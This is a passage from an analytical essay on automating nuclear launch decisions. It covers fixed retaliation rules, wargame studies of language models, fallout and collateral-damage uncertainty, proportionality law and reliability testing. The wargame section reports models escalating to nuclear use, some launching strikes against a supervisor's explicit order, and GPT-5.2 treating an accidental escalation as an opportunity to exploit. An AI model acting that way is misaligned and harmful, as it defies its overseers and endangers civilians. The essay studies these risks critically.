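| The rival destroys the capital | Yes | Yes | Launch | The attacker |
| A warhead explodes by accident at a depot while communications are down | Yes | Yes | Launch | A country that did nothing |
| A third country destroys the capital | Yes | Yes | Launch | A country that did nothing |

The computer receives the same two inputs in every case, so it must give the same response. More accurate sensors would not help, because the sensors are already correct that there has been an explosion and that the leaders are silent. The cases differ in who caused the explosion and whether they meant to, and the computer has no information about either.

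The rule requires two rare events at once, which protects well against accidents when the events have independent causes. But an accidental nuclear explosion can itself cut communications with the leadership. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of such an explosion on a given day is 1 in 10 million, and that communications fail on 1 day in 1,000. If the two are independent, the chance of both on the same day is 1 in 10 billion. If an explosion cuts communications half the time, the chance of both rises to about 1 in 20 million, which is 500 times higher.

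Barrett describes one such scenario, in which terrorists detonate a nuclear bomb near Moscow and the blast cuts the bunker's links to headquarters. He considers an attack by a third country particularly dangerous because the attacker would probably hit communications at about the same time as its other targets.

Switching the system on only in a crisis reduces the number of days on which it can go wrong, but communications are also more likely to fail on those days. In Barrett's scenario, heavy traffic and cyberattacks disrupt the bunker's channels before the bomb goes off.

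Designers could add conditions to the rule for cases they foresee. Requiring several explosions would keep a single accident from triggering a strike. But an enemy who could kill the leadership with one warhead would then escape retaliation, which the system exists to prevent. Requiring radar tracks that show missiles coming from the rival's territory could rule out an attack by a third country. But the radars might not survive the attack, and tracking a missile fired from a submarine would not show whose submarine it was.

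An extra condition sometimes works well. Barrett reports that about eight asteroids a year explode in the atmosphere with the energy of at least a thousand tons of TNT, and about one a year with at least 20 times that. In October 1990 American satellites registered such an explosion over the Pacific as a possible nuclear event, and the Department of Defense took months to establish what it was. Software that relied on light and pressure could make the same mistake. Adding a radioactivity sensor should prevent this, because an exploding asteroid produces no fallout. The sensor would not help in the cases of the accident or the third country, since both involve real nuclear explosions.

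Each fix handles a situation that someone foresaw. It also gives the rule another way to fail during a real attack, because it adds a condition that a damaged sensor might not confirm.

A person in the bunker who knew only the same two facts could not tell the cases apart either. In Barrett's scenario, terrorists have also bombed Washington, which would suggest that the United States was not the attacker, but the Russian official in the bunker doesn't know this. But a person can look for more information, remember what was happening before they went underground, and refuse to launch. Podvig reports that Soviet leaders might have left even a single nuclear explosion unanswered, presumably because they would have taken it for an accident. The stripped-down rule cannot withhold a strike in this way unless its designers include that option.

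### Language models in crisis games

A language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce text. Unlike a fixed rule, it can process a situation its designers never considered, as long as someone can describe it in words. Given a report that the capital was in ruins, that the rival had launched nothing and that a third country had been making threats, a model might conclude that striking the rival would be a mistake. Researchers have tested the broader question of how models behave when they play national leaders in a crisis.

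*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an early experiment that Rivera and colleagues ran in 2024. Five off-the-shelf models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, made decisions for imaginary countries. They could negotiate trade agreements, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons, and a language model generated the consequences. All five showed a statistically significant escalation at the start. Peaceful actions were still more common than aggressive ones, but some of the escalation was sudden and hard to predict, and most of the models occasionally turned to serious violence or nuclear weapons.

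That year Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and that the models' decisions depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario.

Companies have since replaced all the models in these experiments, but the newer ones are not obviously safer. Fujimoto and Benz report that Xu and colleagues (2025) found similar behaviour in 12 later models, including OpenAI's o1, which works through a problem in writing before answering. Stronger reasoning did not remove the risk, and in some simulations models launched nuclear strikes even though a supervisor had ordered them not to.

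Payne, who works at King's College London, ran longer games with three more recent models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model led one of two nuclear-armed superpowers. Every pair of models met six times, and each model also played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, a model wrote an assessment of the situation and forecast its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and selected an action, which could differ from the announced intention. Both sides moved at the same time.

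The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne ranked them on a numerical scale but gave the models only descriptions. The game also simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a model's action with a more aggressive one, to represent a technical failure or an unauthorised act. Only the side that had made the move was told that it was an accident.

In 95 per cent of games, at least one side escalated to tactical nuclear use, meaning limited strikes short of all-out war. In 76 per cent, at least one side escalated to threatening a strategic attack, meaning one aimed at the enemy's homeland.

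| Model | Reached the level of tactical nuclear use | Reached the level of a strategic nuclear threat | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model filled only 14 of the 42 seats in the tournament, so a single game changes its percentage by seven points. The first column may overstate how often models fired nuclear weapons, because it counts every action at or above tactical use on Payne's scale. That includes strategic threats, which rank above tactical use even though they don't involve a detonation.

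Eight of the 30 actions available to the models involved some kind of concession, and no model chose any of them in about 650 decisions. The mildest action they took was a return to the starting positions, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices. After one side made a nuclear threat or strike, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

#### Deadlines, prompts and accidents

Nine of the games had no stated deadline. The other 12 had a final turn that the models knew in advance, though half of these ended in a knockout well before it. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached the tactical nuclear level in 17 per cent of its games and lost every match against another model. With a deadline, it reached that level in every game and won 75 per cent of its matches. Its median peak rose from 175 to 900 on Payne's scale, where tactical use starts at 450 and all-out war is 1,000. Claude's median peak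 was about 850 in both settings.

The deadline may not explain all of this. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, including one about regime survival and another about fear of a first strike, so the scenario changed along with the time limit. He says he cannot fully separate the two effects, but he thinks time pressure is the more likely cause because each model behaved fairly consistently across scenarios.

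The choice of model made a large difference even in the same scenario. In a crisis over an alliance, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling, such as putting forces on alert. When Claude played against Gemini in that scenario, the game reached a strategic nuclear threat and ended after 16 turns.

Some of the aggression probably came from the instructions. The briefing described one country's leader as unpredictable, and Gemini's written reasoning repeatedly presented unpredictability as useful. Some scenarios included a warning that the opportunity might not come again, which Claude cited as a reason to press its advantage. It is therefore hard to know how much of the aggression Payne measured came from the models' own tendencies rather than from playing an assigned role.

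All-out nuclear war occurred three times, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and the game's accident mechanism raised both to all-out war. In the expanded campaign, GPT-5.2 had written that its strikes would avoid population centres and hit only military targets in the disputed territory. The paper's main text is explicit that both escalations were accidental, although a few footnotes list them as GPT-5.2's choices.

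Payne suggests that GPT-5.2's restraint came from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training that rewards a model for answers people approve of. On this view, training raises the threshold for violence, but enough pressure can still overcome it. He says he cannot prove this because he has no access to the details of OpenAI's training.

#### From games to launch decisions

The 95 per cent figure comes from a text game with fictional countries and a winner, in which no one could die, so it does not estimate the chance that a language model would start a real nuclear war. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial and writes that "no one proposes that LLMs should make nuclear decisions". His games also had no human players, so they cannot show that people would have been more careful under the same rules. Lamparth and colleagues did compare models with people, but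 they used older models and a different crisis.

The finding about inconsistency is more robust because it doesn't depend on the games being realistic. GPT-5.2's capabilities stayed the same, but a change in the text it received turned it from the most restrained player into one that reached the nuclear level every time. Someone who had watched only the open-ended games would have judged it safe, and its opponents made this mistake. On the last turn of one game, Gemini predicted a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's record of threatening more than it carried out. GPT-5.2 then began its expanded nuclear campaign.

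The models' behaviour was somewhat consistent. Payne notes that an earlier study of nearly 32,000 decisions in a simpler game, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate, found similar differences between the three companies' models. Gemini was ruthless there too, and OpenAI's models were cooperative. Claude also never reached all-out war in the nuclear games, but 14 appearances are too few to provide much reassurance. A model that went to all-out war in one game out of ten would still have about a 23 per cent chance of avoiding it in 14 games.

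A written rule is much easier to predict than a language model. The rule in the three cases has two yes-or-no inputs, so an engineer can list all four combinations and know what the computer will do in each, although that response is sometimes wrong. A language model can take any text as input, so nobody can list every possible input. If a third country attacks, a model with evidence about who fired could give a better answer than the rule, but its designers could not be sure that it would give the same answer if the report of the attack were worded differently.

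The accidents in Payne's games show the limits of this flexibility. An opponent saw only the escalation and could not tell that it was unintended, so a more capable program would have had the same difficulty as the simple rule. The side that had the accident could tell, and models in that position sometimes tried to exploit the accident. After one, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent might now believe it was willing to escalate unpredictably, and it treated this as an opportunity.

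This inconsistency would also matter if a model only gave advice. Fujimoto and Benz point out that a Pentagon strategy for linking its command systems relies on AI to analyse incoming information and aims to integrate with nuclear command, control and communications. A president who consulted such a system after a warning might have only minutes to respond. Payne's deadlines were a fixed final turn rather than minutes on a clock, so his results cannot predict what a model would recommend then. Still, tests run only in calm conditions would be a poor guide to its advice under a deadline.

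## Why the collateral damage is hard to predict

Physicists understand a nuclear explosion fairly well, but the number of civilians it would kill is much less certain, because it also depends on where people are, which way the wind is blowing, what catches fire and how the attacked country responds. A warhead has the same effects whether a person or software orders the launch, so most of this uncertainty would exist either way, but handing the decision to software adds to it.

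### Heat, blast and fallout

A nuclear explosion releases its energy as heat, a shock wave and radiation. According to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), the heat can burn people and start fires kilometres away, although solid objects and dust in the air can block it. The shock wave knocks down buildings and starts more fires. Some of the radiation arrives immediately, and the rest comes from fallout, the radioactive dust that settles out of the mushroom cloud.

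The amount of fallout depends heavily on the height of the explosion. In a surface burst, the fireball touches the ground and sucks up soil, which mixes with the radioactive remains of the bomb and falls over the following hours and days. In an air burst, the fireball does not touch the ground, so there is much less local fallout, but the blast wrecks ordinary buildings over a wider area. An attacker would normally choose an air burst against a port or an airfield, and a burst at or near the ground against a buried missile silo.

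A weapon's yield is the energy it releases, which engineers measure in kilotons, or thousands of tons of TNT. The blast spreads through a volume of air, so the distance at which it still has a given strength grows with the cube root of the yield:

R₂ ÷ R₁ = (Y₂ ÷ Y₁)^(1/3)

Here R is the radius and Y the yield. The area is proportional to the square of the radius, so it is proportional to the yield to the power 2/3. If one weapon has 30 times the yield of another, its blast reaches about 3.1 times as far and covers about 10 times the area.

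The best height for an air burst also increases with the cube root of the yield. Global Zero (2018), a group that campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons, estimated deaths in American cities using the heights that would kill the most people: 1,386 metres for a 250-kiloton warhead and 1,803 metres for a 550-kiloton one. The second height is 1.3 times the first, which matches the cube root of 550 ÷ 250. This rule applies only to blast. The range of burns grows somewhat faster with yield, at least in clear air, and fallout spreads with the wind.

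### A military site near a town

A simplified example with round numbers shows how much position matters. Suppose a military headquarters lies 6 kilometres from the centre of a circular town. The town has a radius of 2 kilometres and 3,000 people per square kilometre, or about 38,000 in all. If a 10-kiloton air burst wrecks ordinary houses out to 1.5 kilometres, then by the cube-root rule a 300-kiloton weapon would wreck them out to about 4.7 kilometres. The table counts people in the wrecked area rather than deaths.

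| Yield | Where the weapon explodes | Townspeople in the wrecked area |
|---|---|---|
| 300 kilotons | Over the headquarters | 3,500 |
| 300 kilotons | 2 km closer to the town | 25,000 |
| 300 kilotons | 2 km further from the town | None |
| 10 kilotons | Over the headquarters | None |
| 10 kilotons | 2 km closer to the town | None |
| 10 kilotons | Over the town centre | 21,000 |

Moving the larger explosion 2 kilometres towards the town puts seven times as many people in danger. Modern missiles are accurate to well under 2 kilometres, so a shift that large would more likely come from a target that had moved or an error in the coordinates.

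The figures in the table are based on everyone being at home. If 10,000 of the townspeople worked on an industrial estate beside the headquarters, the 300-kiloton weapon would endanger about 12,600 people during working hours, compared with 3,500 at night. Global Zero's casualty estimates used the average number of people in an area over 24 hours. This reflects where people work as well as where they live, but it may not match the number present at any particular hour.

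Now suppose that the headquarters is underground, the attacker uses a surface burst, and dangerous fallout covers a strip 5 kilometres wide and 60 kilometres long. If the wind blows over farmland with 20 people per square kilometre, about 6,000 people live under the strip. If it blows over the town as well, the number rises to about 43,000. Whether these people die depends partly on how soon they find shelter and how long they can stay there. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a study by the US Office of Technology Assessment, lists factors that would change the death toll, including the time of day, the season and the preparations people make in the hours or days before an attack.

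### The same attack on 365 different days

Real fallout spreads in irregular patterns that depend on the weather. *Radioactive Fallout and Potential Fatalities from Nuclear Attacks* (Philippe and Stepanov, 2023) simulated the same attack on every day of 2021 to find out how much the weather matters. The targets were 270 missile silos that China was building in three fields (Yumen, Hami and Ordos). Two 300-kiloton warheads exploded at or near ground level at each silo, and each explosion produced a cloud about 14 kilometres high. A computer model then tracked the radioactive particles for 48 hours, using weather records for that day.

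The researchers added up the radiation that people would receive over two weeks, allowing for the protection from local buildings. They assumed that a dose of 4.1 grays (the standard unit of absorbed radiation) would kill half of those who received it.

On average, 4.6 million people in China died. The silos are in thinly populated areas, but about 80 per cent of the radioactivity started out between 8 and 15 kilometres up, where fast winds usually blow east. About 70 per cent of the deaths came from the attack on Ordos, 700 kilometres west of Beijing. With the weather of 15 December, lethal fallout reached Beijing and the death toll was about 9 million. With the winds of 29 April, the fallout from Ordos travelled south-east, towards other large cities.

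| Country | Average deaths | Deaths on the worst day | Worst day compared with average |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 4,600,000 | 13,900,000 | 3 times |
| North Korea | 7,300 | 427,000 | 59 times |
| South Korea | 6,000 | 230,000 | 38 times |
| Japan | 1,600 | 178,000 | 111 times |
| Mongolia | 500 | 39,000 | 77 times |

The average predicts fallout tolerably well for China but very poorly for its neighbours, because fallout usually misses them but occasionally reaches them in large amounts. A planner who used average winds would conclude that the attack hardly affected Japan.

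Philippe's team also simulated an attack on the 450 American silos, with one 800-kiloton surface burst at each. Scientific American's *Who Would Take the Brunt of an Attack* gives an average of 1.4 million deaths, with a range from 340,000 in the weather of 1 July to 4.6 million in that of 2 December. The weapons, targets and population are the same in each case, so the weather alone changes the toll by a factor of more than 13. Earlier studies used average seasonal winds, which hide this variation.

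Both sets of results come from largely the same researchers and software and cover a single year, so they don't confirm each other independently. They also depend on whether people can take shelter. *Under the Nuclear Cloud*, by the Brown Institute for Media Innovation and Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, assumes that Americans can shelter for several days with food and water. According to Scientific American, deaths could double without suitable shelter. In the Chinese case, removing all protection raises the average from 4.6 million to 18 million.

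The amount of radioactivity each weapon would release is also uncertain. Most of the radioactivity in fallout comes from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, which supplies only part of a thermonuclear weapon's energy. Philippe and Stepanov calculate that the fission yield of each explosion could be from 0.3 to 2.4 times the value they used, depending on the warhead. They also left out radiation from contaminated food and water and from inhaled particles, as well as later deaths from cancer.

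### Fire and smoke

Fire is even harder to predict. According to the National Academies, a blast wave can blow out flames but also leave smouldering rubble that can start larger fires. Researchers don't have a good understanding of how collapsed buildings burn compared with standing ones. The great city fires of the past may be a poor guide because building materials and safety standards have changed. If there is enough fuel and the weather is right, separate fires can merge into a firestorm, which sends up a powerful column of hot air. Where there is less fuel, the wind may instead drive a line of flames across the ground.

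How high the smoke rises largely determines whether the harm stays local. Rain and other processes often remove soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. In the stratosphere, the layer above most weather, soot can stay for years and block sunlight. Temperatures on land would fall, rainfall would change within about two weeks, and harvests could fail in countries that took no part in the war. Scientists still can't reliably predict whether smoke from a burning modern city would rise that high.

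Each step from explosion to fire, smoke, climate and food supply adds uncertainty. The National Academies' committee concluded that these uncertainties, together with a lack of data and tested models, "fundamentally constrain" precise estimates of what any particular nuclear war would do. It proposed four scenarios for future research, involving 2,000, 400 and 150 warheads and a single detonation, but did no modelling of its own and did not estimate their results. Congress had excluded fallout from its task. The report did not settle the scientific argument, as the title of *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate? Scientists Are Divided* (Ross, 2025) indicates.

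These gaps affect any calculation of civilian harm. A planner who leaves out famine because nobody can estimate it is in effect counting famine deaths as zero.

### How armed forces estimate harm from conventional weapons

The American armed forces have a standard method for predicting the civilian harm from conventional strikes. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), which a later edition has replaced, reduces it to five questions. Has someone positively identified the target? Are there civilians or protected sites within range of the weapon's effects? Could a different weapon or method of attack spare them? If not, how many civilians would the attack probably kill or injure? Would that harm be excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and does a more senior commander need to decide?

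Analysts answer these questions by drawing a circle around the target. They take its radius from tables that allow for the weapon's effects and aiming errors. The first circle is large enough for almost any non-nuclear weapon in the American arsenal. If it contains no civilian buildings or other protected sites, the estimate is "low" and the analysis can stop. Otherwise the analysts move to the next of five levels, which allows a smaller circle because it assumes a particular weapon or limits how the crew may use it.

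At the first three levels, the limit is a 10 per cent chance of a serious wound to someone standing in the open. At the fourth, it is 1 per cent structural damage to nearby buildings. If civilians are still inside the circle after that, the analysts estimate casualties from the number of people likely to be there by day or night.

The Joint Chiefs exclude nuclear weapons from this method. The method works by shrinking the circle until there are no civilians inside it, but in the example of the town, the circle for a 300-kiloton weapon was more than 9 kilometres across, and few military targets have that much empty land around them. A circle also doesn't match the area that fallout would cover.

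Some techniques that protect civilians from conventional bombs would make a nuclear strike more harmful to them. For example, a delayed fuze lets a conventional bomb bury itself before it explodes, so the soil absorbs the fragments. But a nuclear explosion at ground level turns soil into fallout.

The method's simplifications also matter more with nuclear weapons. Analysts assume the weapon will work as designed, and they leave out secondary explosions, passing cars and pedestrians because these can't be predicted reliably. With an ordinary bomb, the resulting estimate might be too low by a few deaths, or a few dozen. A nuclear weapon that exploded in the wrong place could kill tens of thousands of people.

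Nuclear planners have their own methods. *Joint Pub 3-12.2*, an older Joint Chiefs of Staff manual of nuclear effects data, included tables for collateral damage and for keeping damage away from particular places. Much of the data was classified, so outsiders cannot easily judge how well such tables account for fire or for fallout hundreds of kilometres away.

### What American guidance says about civilians

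American nuclear plans once deliberately targeted civilians. In 1963 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told the president that 533 warheads would strike "urban industry and government control" in the Soviet bloc. *Creeds and Contestation* (Dill and Sagan, 2025), a history of law and American nuclear planning, recounts that the attacks were meant to destroy 150 cities and 30 per cent of the population. When the United States signed a 1977 treaty on the protection of civilians, it declared that the treaty did not apply to nuclear weapons.

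Official policy is now very different. In 2013 the Obama administration required all nuclear plans to follow the law of armed conflict (LOAC). Under its instructions, as summarised in *Published National Doctrines of Nuclear Weapon States*, planners must apply distinction and proportionality and seek to minimise collateral damage, and the United States will not intentionally target civilians. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, quoted in *The United States has published its Nuclear Declaratory Policy* (2022), the United States promises not to intentionally target civilians "in violation of LOAC".

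The Department of Defense's *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024) repeats that all plans must be consistent with this law. It also tells planners to use as few weapons as they can and to try to end any conflict "at the lowest level of damage possible", but it sets no numerical limit on civilian deaths. The report is a public summary of classified guidance that President Biden reportedly issued in April 2024 (Mount and Kristensen, *Biden Nuclear Weapons Employment Guidance Leaves Nuclear Decisions to Trump*, 2024).

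Dill and Sagan argue that the law has influenced planning. As military lawyers became more involved during the 1990s and again from 2011, planners paid more attention to collateral damage and narrowed the list of industrial targets. But Dill and Sagan also find that American officials interpret the rules in unusual ways, which lets them keep targets that most other interpretations would put in doubt, including an enemy's means of political control and targets whose destruction would also kill huge numbers of civilians. Dill and Sagan want the United States to renounce killing civilians even as a secondary purpose of a strike, and they want planners to consider long-term effects when judging proportionality.

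Lawyers disagree about whether unpredictable harm makes the weapons illegal. A committee of the New York County Lawyers' Association (NYCLA) argues that the United States already accepts that using weapons with uncontrollable effects is unlawful. If the committee is right, the 13-fold difference in fallout from one day to another is evidence that any nuclear strike on silos would be unlawful.

*US Strategic Command on Nuclear Weapons & Laws of Armed Conflict* (Hayes, 2026) summarises papers by lawyers at the command, which is in charge of the American nuclear forces. They argue that no rule bans nuclear weapons as such, but that each strike must pass the same tests as a conventional attack. One of the papers, from 2015, discusses factories that help a war effort only by paying taxes. It says that before anyone attacked such a factory, intelligence rather than speculation would have to establish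 who owned it, how it was linked to military operations and how much civilian harm to expect.

### Can proportionality be a number?

To choose targets lawfully, a program would need the proportionality test in a form it could calculate. The simplest version is a cap on the expected number of civilian deaths.

American forces have used such a number in conventional war. Under the 2015 method, the rules for a campaign could include a cut-off for expected civilian casualties. If the estimate for a target exceeded the cut-off, the target was treated as sensitive and needed further review. The cut-off helped determine who had to decide, but the commander still had to judge whether the harm was excessive. According to Defense Daily, the Pentagon dropped the cut-off from its doctrine in 2018. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told the outlet that such numbers were valuable because they forced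 people to discuss how much civilian harm was acceptable. That discussion would not take place if an autonomous system made the decision.

A cap on expected deaths would also give unstable results for nuclear strikes. Suppose a state set the cap at 2 million. The simulated attack on the American silos would be allowed on an average day, with 1.4 million expected deaths, but not on 2 December, with 4.6 million. If the programmers applied the cap to the worst day of the year, the attack would never be allowed. They would also have to choose whether to count deaths from cancer and famine, and that choice could matter more than the exact level of the cap.

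The other half of the test, military advantage, is even harder because it changes during a war. If a silo contains a missile that is about to destroy a city, hitting the silo could save hundreds of thousands of people. An hour later, the missile has gone and a strike would achieve almost nothing. The fallout would still kill just as many civilians, so a fixed cap on civilian deaths would allow both strikes or neither.

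Programmers could let the cap vary with the value of the target. Someone would then have to decide, perhaps years before the war, how many civilian lives each silo, bunker and port was worth in every situation they could foresee. A cap might still be useful for preventing the most destructive strikes, but a strike below it would not necessarily be proportionate.

### What delegation adds

Much of the uncertainty described so far would exist even if a human made the decision. A president with ten minutes to choose from a list of options would not know how the fires would spread or how many people would find shelter, and might not ask about the wind. Delegating the decision to an autonomous system adds to the danger in four ways: the system could strike on a false premise, strike the wrong target, or rely on conditions that nobody rechecks, and a mistaken strike could provoke retaliation.

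A strike on a false premise is the most serious of these. If software launches because of a false alarm, every casualty is unintended, even if each warhead hits its target. There is no attack to stop, so there is no military advantage to weigh against the deaths. In the simulations, the weather changes the toll from hundreds of thousands to millions, but there would be no deaths without the mistaken launch. A president could make the same mistake, but officers would have a chance to catch it first.

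An unexpected mistaken strike could also kill more people than a similar strike in an expected war, because people near the targets would have had no reason to prepare. The toll could then move from the 4.6 million in the Chinese simulations towards their estimate of 18 million for people without protection. However, fallout takes hours to reach distant cities, so some people there could still take shelter.

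Target lists can be wrong even when the attack is real. For conventional strikes, the Joint Chiefs of Staff require positive identification of the target during planning and again before the attack. If analysts have no images less than 90 days old, they must warn the commander of the extra risk. The Joint Chiefs also note that most incidents of collateral damage result from misidentified targets, which suggests that these checks matter more than precise blast calculations. Planners choose most nuclear targets long in advance. An automatic launch would skip the second identification unless the software could do it.

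This matters much more for mobile missile launchers and temporary command posts than for a silo, which cannot move, although it may be empty. A program that searched for these mobile targets by itself could make a different kind of error. Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher at the UN's disarmament institute, gives the example of a reconnaissance drone that wrongly reports hardly any civilians in an area because of poor data or enemy deception. Soldiers relying on that report might have no time to check it, he says in Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*. If the error had never appeared in tests, they would not know to look for it.

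As a precaution, the United States sets its missiles in peacetime to land in the open ocean, a practice the Department of Defense reaffirmed in 2024. This should greatly reduce the harm if a technical fault launched a missile. It would not help if a program wrongly determined that a war had begun, because the program would then select real targets.

Collateral damage also depends on conditions on the day, which even a correct list of targets doesn't include. In a crisis, families might leave the capital and camp in the countryside, perhaps near a base that planners had recorded as remote. The wind might be blowing towards an ally. A person giving the order could ask about these things and postpone the strike or choose another target. Software could check the weather too, and probably faster, but only if its designers had included that check and decided how the program should respond to a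 bad forecast. Refugees would be harder to account for because there might be no current data on where they had gone.

Retaliation could multiply the harm from any of these errors. Scientific American warns that if a false alarm led the United States to launch its land-based missiles, the other side would almost certainly fire back at military, industrial and population targets. The attacked country's satellites and radars would detect real missiles, and every check would confirm them. If that country had also automated its response, the United States might have no time to explain what had happened.

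The average harm from mistaken launches therefore depends on more than the first strike:

Expected deaths per year = chance of a mistaken launch × (deaths from the strike + chance of a reply × deaths from the reply)

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a mistaken launch is 1 in 10,000 per year, that the strike would kill 1 million people, and that a retaliatory strike would certainly follow and kill another 10 million. The expected toll is 1,100 deaths per year, but the actual toll would be zero in almost every year and 11 million in a year with a mistaken launch.

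### Smaller weapons and better sensors

Supporters of automation could answer that technology should reduce civilian harm. More accurate missiles can destroy a target with a smaller explosion, and modern sensors can show where civilians are and which way the wind is blowing. A program could combine this information in seconds and choose the least harmful option, whereas a president might have to pick from plans that are years old.

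The physics supports part of this argument. In the town example, replacing the 300-kiloton weapon with a 10-kiloton one reduces the number of townspeople in the wrecked area from 3,500 to none. The wrecked area shrinks to about a tenth of its original size, a smaller reduction than the thirtyfold cut in yield.

Fallout from attacks on silos would decrease too. Philippe and Stepanov considered newer fuzes that can destroy a silo by detonating the warhead slightly above it. For a very strong silo, such a burst produces between a quarter and all of the fallout of a surface burst, and half on average. They still conclude that millions of civilians could die. They add that planners might still prefer to explode the second warhead at ground level, because the first could change the terrain around the silo unpredictably.

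Using both improvements would help more. If each warhead had 0.3 times the fission yield in the main simulations, the lowest value that Philippe and Stepanov mention, and each burst produced half the usual fallout, the radioactivity would fall to about 15 per cent of the original amount. But in the simulations, people outdoors in some of the big cities received more than 20 grays on bad days. If the dose fell in proportion, they would still receive more than 3 grays, which can kill. Shelter would save many of these people.

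Better sensing could also remove much of the uncertainty about the wind. The Chinese simulations took eight weeks of processor time to model an attack on each of 365 days, or less than four hours per attack, and a computer with enough processors could model one in minutes. But a president could use the same forecast. This is a good reason to give better information to whoever makes the decision, which doesn't have to be software.

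Smaller weapons are safer only if they hit the right place. In the table, a 10-kiloton weapon over the town centre endangers six times as many townspeople as a 300-kiloton weapon over the headquarters. If lower yields made a state willing to launch ten times as often, the extra strikes could cancel the benefit of the smaller blast area.

In the example of a mistaken launch, cutting deaths from the first strike by 90 per cent would reduce expected deaths only from 1,100 to 1,010 per year, because the other country's retaliation would be as large as before. Sensors that halved the chance of a mistaken launch would reduce expected deaths to 550 per year.

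## How reliable the system must be, and whether tests can show it

A nuclear weapon must always detonate on its target when the president authorises it, and must never detonate for any other reason. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of a U.S. Department of Defense handbook, sets out this always/never requirement. Engineers have expressed part of "never" as numerical limits for the warhead, and they can make a good case that the warhead meets them. Software that decided whether to launch would need to be at least as reliable, but its reliability would be much harder to demonstrate.

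### Why "always" and "never" conflict

Measures that make it easier to carry out a president's launch order also make it easier to launch without one. A U.S. Air Force manual, for example, requires designs that prevent any single operator from transmitting the authorisation and launch command. This stops one disturbed or mistaken officer from starting a war, but a genuine order could fail because one of two officers is dead or refuses to act.

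Suppose each officer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning a launch key without an order and a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing to turn it when ordered to, and that the officers' errors are independent.

| Keys needed to launch | Chance of a launch without an order | Chance that an ordered launch fails |
|---|---|---|
| One officer's key | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Both of two keys | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 500 |
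| Either of two keys | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Any two of three keys | 1 in 330,000 | 1 in 330,000 |

Requiring a second key makes an unordered launch a thousand times less likely but doubles the chance that an ordered one fails. The last row shows that extra people or equipment can reduce this tradeoff. But this works only if the errors are independent. Three computers running the same program would tend to make the same mistake at the same time, so they might be little better than one.

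Automated retaliation favours "always", because it removes people who could stop a mistaken launch. Such a launch could kill millions of people and start a war, which is worse than the weakened deterrence that may result if a missile fails to launch after a real order.

### The standard for warheads

The U.S. Department of Energy's order *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program*, approved in August 2026, sets the current American limits. The probability of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed 1 in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or 1 in a million per accident in abnormal conditions such as a plane crash, a fire or a lightning strike. If the weapon's conventional explosive detonates at a single point, the probability of a nuclear yield above 4 pounds of TNT must also not exceed 1 in a million.

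These limits are demanding. If a country had 5,000 warheads that only just met the first, the chance that any of them would ever detonate prematurely in normal conditions would be about 1 in 200,000.

Nobody has tested a billion warheads, so engineers rely mainly on physical features that keep a weapon safe without anyone having to act. A barrier shields the parts needed for a nuclear explosion from stray electricity. It has two gates, called stronglinks, and each opens only for a particular pattern of long and short pulses that lightning or static is very unlikely to produce. Other parts, called weaklinks, are essential for detonation but fail early in a fire or crash, which disables the weapon before the barrier fails.

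This reasoning does not apply to launch software. A warhead has to withstand heat, shock and voltage, and engineers know roughly how much of each will break a given part, whereas a launch program would have to handle misread sensors, severed communications, deception and the intentions of foreign governments. If the program's assessment of a crisis were wrong, no component would fail safely in response.

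The limits also apply only before the warhead receives its enabling signals. If a program launched a missile because of a false alarm and sent all the correct signals, the warhead would detonate over its target and still meet the standard.

One of these signals is supposed to show that a person intends to use the weapon. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, the weapon cannot store the pattern for that stronglink, and a human must enter it. A fully automatic launch system would presumably have to store the pattern somewhere and send it by itself. The stronglink would still block current from lightning, but the signal would no longer show that anyone had decided to fire.

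The U.S. Department of Defense's nuclear weapon safety manual, *DoDM 3150.02* (2014), requires the armed forces to prevent inadvertent launches in all normal and credible abnormal conditions. It states this requirement as a flat prohibition rather than a probability. The U.S. Department of Energy concedes in its own order that "prevent" implies a certainty nobody can guarantee, so anyone who wanted to automate the launch decision would still have to say how much risk was acceptable.

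### How many trials a proof would take

Suppose a program makes the wrong decision with probability p whenever it faces a false alarm. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without a mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who want to be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below p need enough trials to bring this chance down to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ 3 ÷ p

In other words, a program that really did fail at the rate p would have only a 1 in 20 chance of passing.

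| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures | Time at one trial a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10 months |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 8 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 8,200 years |

A single failure raises the number of trials needed from about 3 ÷ p to about 4.7 ÷ p. If engineers correct the fault, the program is different, so strictly speaking they have to start counting trials again.

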